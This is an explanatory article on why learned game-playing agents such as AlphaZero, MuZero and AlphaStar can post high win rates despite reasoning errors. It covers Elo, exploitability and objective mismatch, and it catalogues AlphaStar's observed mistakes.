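# Learned game-playing agents that win despite reasoning errors

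## How learned game agents choose moves, and what counts as an error in their reasoning

A learned game-playing agent is a program that learns to play from recorded games, practice or both, instead of following a hand-written strategy. Such agents have beaten top professionals or champion programs at chess, shogi, Go and the video game StarCraft II. Their developers mostly report how often they win, which doesn't show how the agents chose their moves. An agent can make many errors in choosing moves and still win. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) examined an agent that won 80 to 90 percent of its games against other trained agents, even though it predicted that damaged bases would regain health, which the game's rules do not allow. Whether such an error matters, and how anyone would notice it, depends on what the agent computes before it acts.

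### StarCraft II

In a *real-time strategy game*, players gather resources, build and fight at the same time, without taking turns. AI researchers have mostly settled on StarCraft II, from Blizzard Entertainment. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, describe the usual match between two players. Each player starts with a small base and some workers, who collect minerals and gas. The player spends these on buildings that produce an army, and wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. A "fog of war" hides everything out of sight of a player's own units, so players have to send a scout to see what the opponent is building.

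A match lasts from a few minutes to an hour, and people typically issue 30 to 300 commands a minute. Most of these are small, such as selecting or moving a unit, but the effect of choosing which building to put up first may become clear only when the armies meet much later. Vinyals and colleagues let their programs act about 180 times a minute, so a fifteen-minute match would contain about 2,700 actions, all judged by a single win, draw or loss. They also supplied a running score, based on resources, units and buildings, which gives feedback throughout the match. This score tracks winning only loosely, and they treated the final result as the reward that matters.

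### Training by results

In *reinforcement learning*, the program plays and receives a numerical reward (for StarCraft II, usually +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). An algorithm then adjusts the weights of the program's neural network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. In *self-play*, the opponents are copies or earlier versions of the program itself. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's post about its StarCraft II agent, traces this idea back to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that IBM researchers developed in 1992. It also describes a well-known problem in which successive versions cycle through the same strategies. For example, a rock-paper-scissors program that favours rock loses to a successor that plays paper, which loses to one that plays scissors, which loses to one that plays rock.

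AlphaStar was trained in two stages, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The network first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. It then played in a "league" of past versions and of agents trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents. This stage aimed to maximise the win rate against a mixture of those opponents.

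Training can produce up to three relevant components. A *policy* is a rule, usually a neural network, for choosing an action in a given situation. AlphaStar's policy uses everything observed since the start of the match to assign a probability to each possible action. A *value function* is a learned estimate of the chance of winning from a given state. It helps with the problem of the 2,700 actions because an action that raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.60 can receive credit immediately, before the match ends. A *transition model* learns to predict the next state from the current state and the players' actions.

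AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, shows how little information from outside this kind of training needs. Its network takes a position and returns move probabilities **p** and an expected result *v*. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained it to make this quantity small:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

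Here *z* is the actual result of the game, so the first term grows with the gap between the forecast and that result. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards **π**, the probabilities from a search through possible continuations. The last term only keeps the weights θ from growing too large. Apart from the rules of the game, *z* is the only information in the sum that comes from outside the program.

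### One choice, worked through

A *decision point* is a moment when the agent must choose an action. At each one, a *planning-based agent* builds a *search tree*, a branching set of imagined futures, and compares these futures to choose its action. The simplest way to compare them is *minimax*, in which the agent assumes the opponent will make the most damaging reply and chooses the action whose worst case is best.

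In an invented strategy game, the agent can attack, expand its economy or fortify its base, and the opponent can reply by attacking or expanding. There are six possible futures after two steps, the agent's action and the opponent's reply. The transition model predicts the state at the end of each future, and the value function estimates the agent's chance of winning from that state.

| Agent's action | Opponent attacks | Opponent expands | Worst case |
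|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Expand | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Fortify | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The agent chooses to fortify. The highest value in the table, 0.80, does not affect this choice because a competent opponent would not allow that outcome.

Real trees are larger and need pruning. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) built an agent for a small strategy game called Tug of War. The agent looks two rounds ahead, with both sides moving in each round. In each round, it uses a learned ranking to choose which of each side's actions to follow up and which to drop. AlphaZero runs many simulated continuations instead of computing a plain minimax. It spends more of them on moves that its network rates as promising, and favors the moves it visited most.

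### What "internal reasoning" can mean

A program's "internal reasoning" can mean the intermediate results that it computes between observing and acting, and that influence its action. A program can reason in this sense without thinking as people do. Different kinds of agents vary considerably in what these results are and whether a person can read them.

Errors are easy to check for in the Tug of War agent because its tree consists of states that a person can read, such as the number of soldiers and the health left in each base. Lam and colleagues treat each predicted effect, each value at the end of a branch and each pruned branch as a reasoning step that someone can check. *Beyond Value* turned such checks into *query rules*, logical tests that search a tree for states or predictions that should never, or almost never, occur. There is less to check in AlphaZero because its imagined positions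 come from the actual rules and are therefore always possible, though its estimates of them can still be wrong.

Reasoning errors are harder to identify in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that has to learn its own model of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) does not require MuZero's hidden states to match the real state of the board. These states are lists of numbers used to predict rewards, values and good moves. MuZero searches a tree, but nobody can look at a node and say that a piece is on the wrong square. Lam and colleagues therefore excluded agents of this type from the scope of their query rules.

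A *reactive agent* maps a state directly to an action and builds no tree. AlphaStar, for example, used its value function only in training, and its policy runs alone during a match. Such an agent may still reason internally, but the reasoning would be in the network's activity, where no part is labelled "prediction". When Schrittwieser and colleagues cut MuZero's search in Atari games to a single simulation, the policy chose the moves by itself and still played well. They suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of searching.

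Language models, which are neural networks that produce text, add the ability to write down reasons. Those that play StarCraft II mostly leave the control of individual units to other software. *TextStarCraft II*, an interface from 2024, recast the game as a series of high-level choices, according to *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026). *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) reports that most of the models the interface's developers tested on it beat the game's built-in opponent at level 5 of 10. The simplest agent in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) receives the state of the game as text, along with some expert advice, and must return commands that the game can execute immediately. Speed is an obstacle. *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework for Efficient Decision Making in Real-Time Strategy Scenarios* (2026) attributes slow responses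 to the volume of observations, and *Orak* (2025), a set of video-game tests for language models, paused StarCraft II while the model worked out its answer.

"Reasoning" has two easily confused meanings for these agents. One is the computation inside the network, which is about as opaque as AlphaStar's. The other is *stated reasoning*, the beliefs or reasons the agent writes down, which may differ from what produced its action.

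### Win rate and Elo

An agent's *win rate* is the share of games it wins against a given set of opponents under given conditions. The opponents and conditions matter as much as the share. An early AlphaStar agent, trained by imitation learning and some fine-tuning but not yet by reinforcement learning, won 96 percent of its games against the built-in "Elite" opponent when both played Protoss, one of the game's three factions. Vinyals and colleagues rated that agent's Protoss play at 3,607 points on Blizzard's scale and the final AlphaStar's at 6,275. Taken literally, the scale's formula implies that the earlier agent would win about one game in a million against the later one.

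Ratings exist to deal with this dependence on the opponent. The best known is the system that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. It gives every player a number *R*, and the difference between two numbers predicts the score, with a draw counting as half a win:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A player with a 100-point Elo lead has an expected score of 64 percent, and a 200-point lead raises it to 76 percent. Players gain points when they do better than predicted and lose points when they do worse. Elo wanted "as close an estimate as possible of the current playing strength", according to a 1961 passage quoted in *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022).

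Only the differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) used a program that plays its chosen game perfectly on small boards and set that program's rating to zero, so every other rating measured distance from perfect play. StarCraft II has no perfect player to anchor the scale. Elo's formula also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C, so it fails when strategies beat each other in a cycle. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where all three moves would earn the same rating and the formula would predict an even contest between rock and paper, although paper always beats rock.

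Win rate and Elo are *outcome metrics*, scores that depend only on how games end. They became standard for good reasons. Game results are undisputed, and people, search programs and language models can all be rated on the same scale, however they work internally. Researchers can also collect many results. For Game Arena, a public competition between language models, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promises over a hundred matches between every pair of models. Win rate is also the natural measure for an agent trained to maximise it. But *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), a survey of such systems, calls win rate relatively rough and doubts that it captures every aspect of an agent. For example, it does not measure an agent's *exploitability*, which is how much the agent loses, compared with optimal play, against the opponent best suited to beat it.

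### Four things that can be wrong

When an agent makes a move, its internal prediction, its evaluation, its chosen action or any reason it states can be wrong. Only the action affects the opponent. The invented game above can show each of these errors occurring without the other three.

Suppose that buildings in that game can't be repaired and that the agent's base has 800 points of health. For the future in which the agent fortifies and the opponent attacks, the transition model predicts a base with 900 points, which is impossible. The value function then rates this state at 0.70, which may be exactly right for a player who really had 900 points. If the true figure were 700, the chance of winning might be 0.62. The error doesn't change the agent's choice, because the worst case for fortifying is still the 0.55 in the next column, and fortifying is still the best action.

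Now suppose all six predictions are accurate, but the value function is wrong about one of them. It gives 0.80 to the future in which the agent attacks and the opponent expands, when the true chance is 0.60. Attacking still has a worst case of 0.35, so the agent fortifies as before. Whether an error does harm depends on where it occurs in the tree. If the value function had instead lowered the worst case for fortifying from 0.55 to 0.38, expanding would have had the best worst case, at 0.40, and the agent would have wrongly expanded.

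An agent can choose the wrong action even when every number in the table is right. MuZero picks its move at random, with probability proportional to how often the search visited each option, and an agent that did the same here would sometimes expand when it should fortify. Pruning is a less clear-cut case. If there were a fourth option, a raid on the enemy's workers, with a worst case of 0.60, and the ranking placed it so low that the search never explored it, the agent would miss its best move even though nothing in the remaining tree was false. This could equally be called an evaluation error, since the ranking is itself a learned estimate, and Lam and colleagues trace all of their agent's inferior play to its learned parts.

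The stated reason for a move can be false even when the predictions, the evaluations and the move itself are sound. Suppose a language model comments on the agent's moves. The agent correctly fortifies, and the comment reads, "Fortify, because the opponent's best reply is to attack." In the search tree, the opponent's best reply is actually to expand.

A *reasoning error* is a false prediction, evaluation or inference used in choosing an action, whether or not it changes the action or the result. The 900-point base is a reasoning error even though it did no damage. An unlucky random draw is not, and neither is the false comment, because it came after the choice. The base is also a *common-sense error*, meaning that anyone who knows the basic rules would immediately see it is wrong. The mistaken 0.80 is not a common-sense error, because it would take a strong player or a great many trial games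 to show that the figure should be 0.60.

When a language model plays without search, there is no search tree to check its comments against. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* ranks such models by their results, including at Werewolf, a game of hidden roles in which players argue and vote. In the chess part of the announcement, which DEV Community reposted, Google reports the top Elo ratings and adds that the models' "thoughts" reveal strategic reasoning about piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Those written thoughts may well mention pawn structure, but a high rating can't show whether pawn structure affected the choice of move.

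## Theory: why a high win rate is compatible with wrong reasoning

An agent can have a high win rate despite reasoning errors partly because a win rate is an average, and many errors have little or no effect on it. In other cases, an incorrect value inside the agent still leads to the right move.

### Positions that never arise

Let π be the agent's policy, μ the opponent's policy and *z* one complete game, from the first move to the last. The expected win rate is

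$$W(\pi,\mu)=\sum_z P(z\mid\pi,\mu)\,u(z)$$

where *u*(*z*) is 1 if the agent wins that game and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of a game is the product of the probabilities of every choice and chance event in it. If the two players never steer a game into some position, every game that passes through that position has probability zero. The agent could play perfectly there or surrender at once, and *W* would be the same.

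Game theorists have long known that a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy, can contain blunders in positions that never arise. Suppose an opponent can open by expanding, which gives the agent a 0.50 chance of winning, or by rushing in with a few early units. Defending against the rush would give the agent a 0.90 chance, but its policy is to ignore the rush, which gives it only 0.60. The opponent still prefers to expand, because that leaves the agent with the lower chance. The agent gains nothing by learning to defend, because the rush never comes. Neither player can improve alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium despite the blunder. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* rules out such blunders because it requires equilibrium play from every position onwards, including those that never arise.

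A Nash equilibrium limits how bad such a blunder can be. If ignoring the rush left the agent with a 0.30 chance of winning, the opponent would rush, so the two strategies would not be in equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, an agent in equilibrium can only waste the advantage it gains from an opponent's mistake. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) suggests that stricter kinds of equilibrium could help superhuman game programs exploit such mistakes. But training doesn't guarantee that an agent reaches any equilibrium, so its play in unvisited positions may be bad enough to lose.

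Subgame perfection gives little help in games with hidden information, because players often don't know exactly which position they are in. Theorists instead imagine players with "trembling hands", who make every possible move with at least some small probability, so play can reach every part of the game tree. The theorist then lets that probability shrink to zero, as *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2017) explains. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) gives an efficient way to compute one equilibrium of this family exactly, but only if someone can write out the full game tree, which nobody can do for StarCraft II. Like the trembles, random exploration during training leads an agent to positions it would otherwise miss, though mostly ones close to its usual path.

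Beliefs, like actions, can be wrong in positions that never arise during play. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine described a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which players correctly predict their opponents' moves in the positions that arise but may be wrong about their moves in all others. The false beliefs last because players never observe anything that contradicts them.

A learned transition model can have a similar problem. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied cart-pole, a simulated task in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. They trained models on data from the controller's own attempts, which mostly pass through states that lead to success. These models did not accurately describe the full range of possible states, and their error on data from that range grew quickly during training. A shortage of losing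 positions in training may likewise explain some of the Tug of War agent's impossible predictions.

### Situations that arise rarely

Most neglected positions do come up now and then. Suppose an agent normally wins 90 percent of its games but handles one situation, perhaps an early attack from the air, so badly that it wins only 20 percent of the games in which it occurs. If *q* is the share of games with such an attack, the win rate is

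$$W = 0.90(1-q)+0.20q = 0.90-0.70q$$

With *q* at 2 percent, the agent wins 88.6 percent of its games instead of 90. To notice the drop, a tester could compare the flawed version with a repaired one. The usual approximation for the number of games that each version has to play is

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true win rates. The 1.96 allows a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference between equally good versions, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For 0.900 and 0.886, the answer is roughly 7,600 games per version.

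| Share of games with the attack | Win rate | Games per version to detect the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.893 | about 29,700 |
| 2% | 0.886 | about 7,600 |
| 10% | 0.830 | about 370 |
| 50% | 0.550 | about 22 |

Halving the frequency of the attack roughly quadruples the number of games needed to detect the flaw. A hundred games are close to useless when the attack occurs in only 2 percent of games. The flaw then reduces the agent's wins by 1.4 on average, while luck typically moves the total by about three wins in either direction. There is also a 13 percent chance that the attack never occurs in those games.

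If an opponent can force the situation, *q* is 1 and the agent wins only 20 percent of its games. It is hard to know which situation to test, but once that is known, the flaw is easy to measure. In ten games that all begin with the air attack, a sound agent would win five or fewer about once in 600 tries, and the flawed agent would do so 99 percent of the time.

If a failure never occurs in *n* independent games, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. This "rule of three" holds because a failure with rate *p* has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ of never occurring in *n* games, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 300 games without the failure make a rate above 1 percent unlikely, but they are quite compatible with a rate of one failure in every 150 games.

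These calculations assume that later games will have the same mix of opponents and situations as the tested ones. Lam and colleagues were worried about this assumption when they proposed testing an agent's predictions as well as its results. They warn that a systematic error in an agent's model may go unnoticed in evaluation and still cause rare but serious failures after deployment.

### Strength in other parts of the game

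A weakness that affects every game can also have little effect on the win rate if the agent is much better than its opponents at something else. Elo's formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose that strengths and weaknesses add up in rating points, which is a simplification, and that an agent's failure to scout lowers its rating by 100 points.

| Rating lead from everything else | Expected score with good scouting | Expected score without it |
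|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 800 | 0.990 | 0.983 |

Poor scouting lowers an agent's win rate by 14 percentage points against an equal opponent, but by less than one point if the agent has an 800-point rating lead, perhaps from very precise unit control. Training on results then does little to teach the agent to scout, because better scouting would hardly raise its reward. If a rule change later removed the advantage in unit control, the agent would lose most of its games to opponents it used to beat.

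In a game-playing program, search can make up for a neural network's poor judgement. For *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained their own version of AlphaZero and tested it against Stockfish, a conventional chess program with adjustable strength. The neural network alone could not beat Stockfish at level 0, the weakest setting they mention, but with search it beat level 5. The result with search is therefore a poor guide to the network's unaided judgement.

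### Opponents who leave the weakness alone

A tester who uses several opponents usually averages over them:

$$W=\sum_j w_j\,p_j$$

Here *p*ⱼ is the agent's win rate against opponent *j*, and *w*ⱼ is that opponent's share of the games. If only one opponent in fifty exploits a weakness, that weakness gets a fiftieth of the weight. This would matter less if strength were *transitive*, meaning it had no rock-paper-scissors cycles. The tester could then check the agent against only the strongest available player.

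Real programs can beat each other in a cycle. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, examined published results for seven variants of AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, and for an older program called Zen. A variant that used a value network beat one that used a policy network 70 percent of the time, the policy variant beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value variant 60 percent of the time. Elo ratings fitted to the eight programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings, giving the policy variant a 59 percent chance against the value variant and the value variant a 58 percent chance against Zen. Someone who tested the value variant only against the policy variant would have missed whatever Zen exploited.

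Changing the mix of opponents can also change a ranking, even when the agents stay the same. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99 percent of the time. All three have an average win rate of 50 percent. If someone enters a second copy of C, B's average rises to 66 percent and A's falls to 34 percent. Near-copies are common because developers test new versions against old ones, and seven of the eight Go programs above were versions of AlphaGo. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that Chatbot Arena uses Elo to rank language models.

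Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging* as a remedy. Two imaginary players each pick a mixture of agents and try to beat the other's mixture. The equilibrium mixture sets the weights, and each agent is scored on its performance against it. Adding a copy of an agent doesn't change the result, because the copy only shares the original's weight. But the method can put a lot of weight on a small part of the data. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) applied it to ten teams of simulated football players, and only three received any weight. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) similarly objects that agents may end up being judged on just a few tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues say that the method is only as good as its data, and no weighting can account for an opponent that nobody entered.

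Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that cycles are very large at middling strength and shrink towards the top. They picture a typical game as a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends, where height represents strength and width represents the amount of cycling.

The proof that long cycles exist uses a set of strategies that each encode an identification number in their first moves. Each player decodes the other's number, looks up in a shared table which of them is supposed to win, and plays to produce that result. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, so it can contain one very long cycle. The length of the cycle depends on how much information a player can send before the result is settled. In Go this is at least 1,000 bits, which gives a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. For ten minutes of StarCraft,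 it is at least 36,000 bits.

Nobody would play these strategies, so the proof is little evidence of how often cycles occur among ordinary players. To investigate that, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 search-based agents per game, including some that tried to lose, and the results in the real games had the predicted shape. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in data on Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

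A narrow top would make win rates between very strong agents more reliable, but even on a 3×3 Go board, the strongest strategies did not reduce to a single style of play. The StarCraft II strategies came from AlphaStar's training, so the data don't cover games against styles of play that this training never produced.

### Exploitability

Exploitability replaces the average over opponents with the worst case. If *v*\* is the result that optimal play guarantees, an agent with policy π has an exploitability of

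$$\delta(\pi)=v^*-\min_{\mu}v(\pi,\mu)$$

Timbers and colleagues average this quantity over the two player positions. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the optimal strategy is to choose each move with equal probability, which guarantees an average of 0. A player who always chooses rock scores −1 against paper and so has an exploitability of 1, but still breaks even on average against the optimal strategy. Even a long match against an optimal opponent can therefore fail to reveal an obvious weakness.

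Timbers and colleagues found a similar gap in Leduc poker, a very small version of poker that researchers use because they can calculate a strategy's worst-case loss exactly. They trained an agent with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and matched it against a nearly unexploitable strategy. The agent lost only 0.72 chips a game, but the best possible opponent would have taken 2.39. A player choosing moves at random would have lost slightly less in its worst case, 2.37 chips.

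The flaw can be just as large in programs that do well in competition. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) tested existing poker programs, including those that placed second and third in that year's Annual Computer Poker Competition. All were substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. Programs that saved computation by treating similar hands as identical lost an average of more than three big blinds a hand against their worst-case opponent (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). Their opponents in the competition evidently did not exploit them to that extent.

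Exploitability is less informative in games such as chess and Go, where both players see everything. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns both lose every game in the worst case, so they are equally exploitable. Timbers and colleagues therefore also consider how hard it is to find a winning line. They freeze the agent and train a second program to beat it. The second program's results give a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, and the amount of training it needs indicates how hard the weakness is to find.

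In Go, an AlphaZero-style agent beat two established programs, Pachi and GNU Go, in every game. A trained opponent still learned to beat it, though this took much longer when the agent searched more. The opponent won because the computer rules counted its "dead" stones, which could no longer avoid capture. Human players would have removed those stones and given the agent the win. The agent had trained under the same kind of rules, yet it predicted victory until the very end. In the final positions, its network valued passing at 1.0, or certain victory, even though passing ended the game and lost it. In one case a long search lowered the estimate to 0.23, but by then the search had visited the move so often that the agent passed anyway. Later attacks on much stronger Go programs took the same general approach.

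Failing to find an exploit is weaker evidence than finding one. In chess, the trained opponent beat a version of the agent from early in training but not the later versions. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the opponent never happened to win a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from.

### Wrong numbers that lead to the right move

Each of these weaknesses lowers the agent's chance of winning against some opponent, but an internal error may not lower it at all. In the invented strategy game, the worst-case chances of winning were 0.35 for attacking, 0.40 for expanding and 0.55 for fortifying. Suppose the value function returns the square of each true chance. The values become 0.12, 0.16 and 0.30, which are badly wrong, but the agent still fortifies. Minimax only compares values, so any distortion that keeps them in the same order leaves the agent's choice unchanged.

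Squaring every win probability keeps the individual probabilities in order, but it can change the order of their averages. Suppose an agent must choose between a safe option with a 0.60 chance of winning and a gamble with equal chances of leading to a position worth 0.90 or one worth 0.20, for an average of 0.55. After squaring, the safe option is worth 0.36 and the gamble about 0.43, so the agent chooses the gamble even though it wins less often. This matters in any game where an agent has to average over luck or cards it can't see.

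Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make a stronger case for harmless errors. They look at a basic step in planning, which estimates the value of a state from the immediate reward and the value of whatever comes next:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\pi}[v](s)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\,]$$

The policy π chooses the action *A*, the model supplies the reward *r* and the next state *S*′, and the value function *v* assigns that state a value. The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if, from every state, the expected value of *r* + γ*v*(*S*′) is the same in both models for every policy and value function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions will compute the same values with either model.

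For example, the transition model in the invented game predicts an impossible base with 900 points of health when the true figure is 700. Suppose the value function depends only on the armies and on whether each base is still standing. It then gives both states the same value, so the false prediction has no effect on a search that stops there. A list of the model's errors would include this one, even though correcting it wouldn't improve any move.

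Training a small network to predict every detail of a complicated game can make it worse at planning, because those details use up capacity that planning might need. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an image-predicting model that may learn mainly the background, which fills most of the picture, and miss the small moving objects that matter for control. Grimm and colleagues compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained for accurate prediction on three simple tasks, including cart-pole. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, and their advantage was largest when the models had little capacity. Grimm and colleagues suggest that the same principle helps explain MuZero's success, though later experiments on MuZero's model complicate that explanation.

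Developers train a model to predict well and then use it to win reward, which is a different goal. Lambert and colleagues call this problem *objective mismatch*. They trained 1,000 models for cart-pole and 2,400 for a simulated running robot, and found no clear relation between a model's accuracy across the full range of states and the reward that a controller earned with it. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a later survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), concludes that a model's accuracy and the quality of the actions chosen with it are often uncorrelated.

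A model can also plan worse even as its predictions become more accurate. Lambert and colleagues took a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176, close to an expert's score, and adjusted only its last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters. They searched for changes that would lower the reward without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98, while the measured accuracy improved slightly. A count of false predictions is therefore a poor substitute for a win rate, because where a model's errors occur can matter more than how many it makes. Cart-pole is a control task without an opponent, and an opponent who looked for the harmful errors would make their location matter more.

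### When harmless errors stop being harmless

Whether errors in an agent's value estimates change its choice depends on how close the best actions are in value. If every estimate is wrong by at most ε, the agent is certain to choose the best action only when that action leads the next best by more than 2ε. In the invented game, fortifying leads expanding by 0.15, so errors of up to 0.07 can't change the choice. If the lead were 0.02, an error of just over 0.01 in each estimate could. A wrong choice caused by these errors loses at most 2ε in true value, so a single one rarely matters, but the losses can add up over a match with thousands of actions.

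Deeper search can also expose an error that doesn't affect a shallow search. Value equivalence for one step doesn't guarantee it for two, because the second step applies the model to its own prediction. Grimm and colleagues prove that planning stays correct if the set of value functions is closed, meaning that a planning step never produces a function outside it. The simple value function in the invented game fails this condition. Suppose the next attack does 800 points of damage. The real base has 700 points and falls, but the predicted base survives with 100. A search that goes one step further would wrongly evaluate the base as standing, so more computation could make this agent play worse.

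A new opponent can have the same effect without any change to the agent. If earlier opponents never did more than 300 points of damage in one attack, the difference between 700 and 900 points never decided whether the base survived the next attack. It can once an opponent does 800 points of damage in one attack. Mathematically, this amounts to adding a policy to the set for which the models must agree. Each independent policy or value function added leaves less room for error. For a game with 10 states and 3 actions, a transition model has 270 free numbers. A bound that Grimm and colleagues prove implies that requiring equivalence for three independent policies and five independent value functions leaves at most 150 dimensions of freedom. With ten independent value functions, only the true model remains.

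*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) makes a similar practical distinction. It considers objective mismatch often acceptable when an agent has a single, fixed task, because the model then needs to be right only about the situations that the agent's own policy produces. It considers dealing with the mismatch critical when the environment changes. The task is close to fixed when the agent plays a fixed set of opponents, but not after a public release, when anyone can try a new strategy.

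## Observation of matches: AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

Watching an agent play is the most direct way to look for errors that its win rate doesn't show. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are the best-known agents for complex real-time games, and both played members of the public in 2019. Their developers released recordings, in which experienced players found moves that no competent person would make. The recordings are much weaker evidence for the broader conclusion some of these players drew, that AlphaStar could not reason about cause and effect at all.

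### AlphaStar's results

DeepMind entered AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online matchmaking service. Each of the game's factions (Protoss, Terran and Zerg) had its own agent, which DeepMind tested at three stages of training. AlphaStar Supervised had only imitated human games, AlphaStar Mid had also trained in the league for 27 days, and AlphaStar Final had trained there for 44 days. Vinyals and colleagues place Supervised above 84 percent of human players and Mid in the top 0.5 percent. Final reached Grandmaster, Battle.net's highest league, with all three factions and ranked above 99.8 percent of the roughly 90,000 active players on the European server.

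Vinyals and colleagues give ratings but no win total. *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) lists the result of every game the Final agents played on Battle.net. These results add up to 61 wins in 90 games.

| AlphaStar Final | Wins against Grandmasters | Wins against Masters, the next league down | Wins against unranked players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 11 of 14 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 1 |
| Terran | 5 of 15 | 13 of 14 | 0 of 1 |
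| Zerg | 7 of 13 | 11 of 16 | 0 of 1 |
| All | 23 of 42 | 38 of 45 | 0 of 3 |

AlphaStar won slightly more than half of its games against Grandmasters. Battle.net pairs players of similar strength, so even very good players lose often, and AlphaStar's rating is a better measure of its strength than its 61 wins. In one of those wins, the opponent quit a second after the game started.

### Buildings and invisible units

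In the best-known clip of an AlphaStar error, the Terran agent had built factories around its own new units, which couldn't get out. Terran factories can fly, so a person would lift one out of the way. AlphaStar instead destroyed one, then began rebuilding it before the units had left. The name of the recording shows that the player was AlphaStar Mid, not the Grandmaster agent, as critics had claimed. Mid was already better than nearly all human players, so the clip shows that a highly rated agent can make such an error. It doesn't show whether the error survived the remaining 17 days of training.

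The Final agents made similar errors. The Terran agent repeatedly tried to build on "creep", a substance that Zerg players spread over the ground and that Terran players can't build on. Liu found that in one game it kept giving such orders for about five minutes, and the game rejected them all. The agent had the information to avoid this common-sense error, since the inputs that Vinyals and colleagues list include maps of the creep and of where building is possible. But the inputs don't include the game's error messages, so the agent may have had no direct sign that an order had been rejected.

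Blocked paths caused similar trouble. When one opponent closed off a base with buildings, the Zerg agent's units ran back and forth outside. The agent had the stronger army but didn't attack, and it eventually lost. In another game, the Protoss agent kept ordering short-range soldiers to attack a cannon surrounded by enemy workers. The soldiers couldn't reach the cannon without killing the workers first.

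Liu's main example of missing reasoning involves Lurkers, Zerg units that can attack while invisible. They repeatedly drove back the Protoss agent's army for several minutes without the agent building a detector to reveal them. Liu asks whether the agent had learned at all that invisible units call for a detector. But Liu's summary mentions that the agent had lost an Observer, which is a detector, and did not replace it. The agent could evidently build detectors, although it may have built this one for another reason. Failing to replace the Observer is an error, but a smaller one than never having learned what detectors are for.

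Liu also describes a race in which each army was destroying the other side's base. AlphaStar had a population of 135 to its opponent's 38, but it lost because all its buildings were destroyed first. Liu concludes that AlphaStar had not learned the rule for winning. That rule decided the reward in every training game, so it is more likely that such races were too rare in training for AlphaStar to learn to play them.

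### Scouting and adaptation

Liu recorded whether AlphaStar sent scouts in each game. The Protoss agent scouted in 15 of its 30 games, all against Terran or Zerg opponents. The Terran agent scouted in five games, and only around its own base, where a Terran opponent might hide a barracks. The Zerg agent never sent a worker to scout. It relied on Overlords, which are slow flying units, and sometimes lost to early attacks that a worker could have discovered in time.

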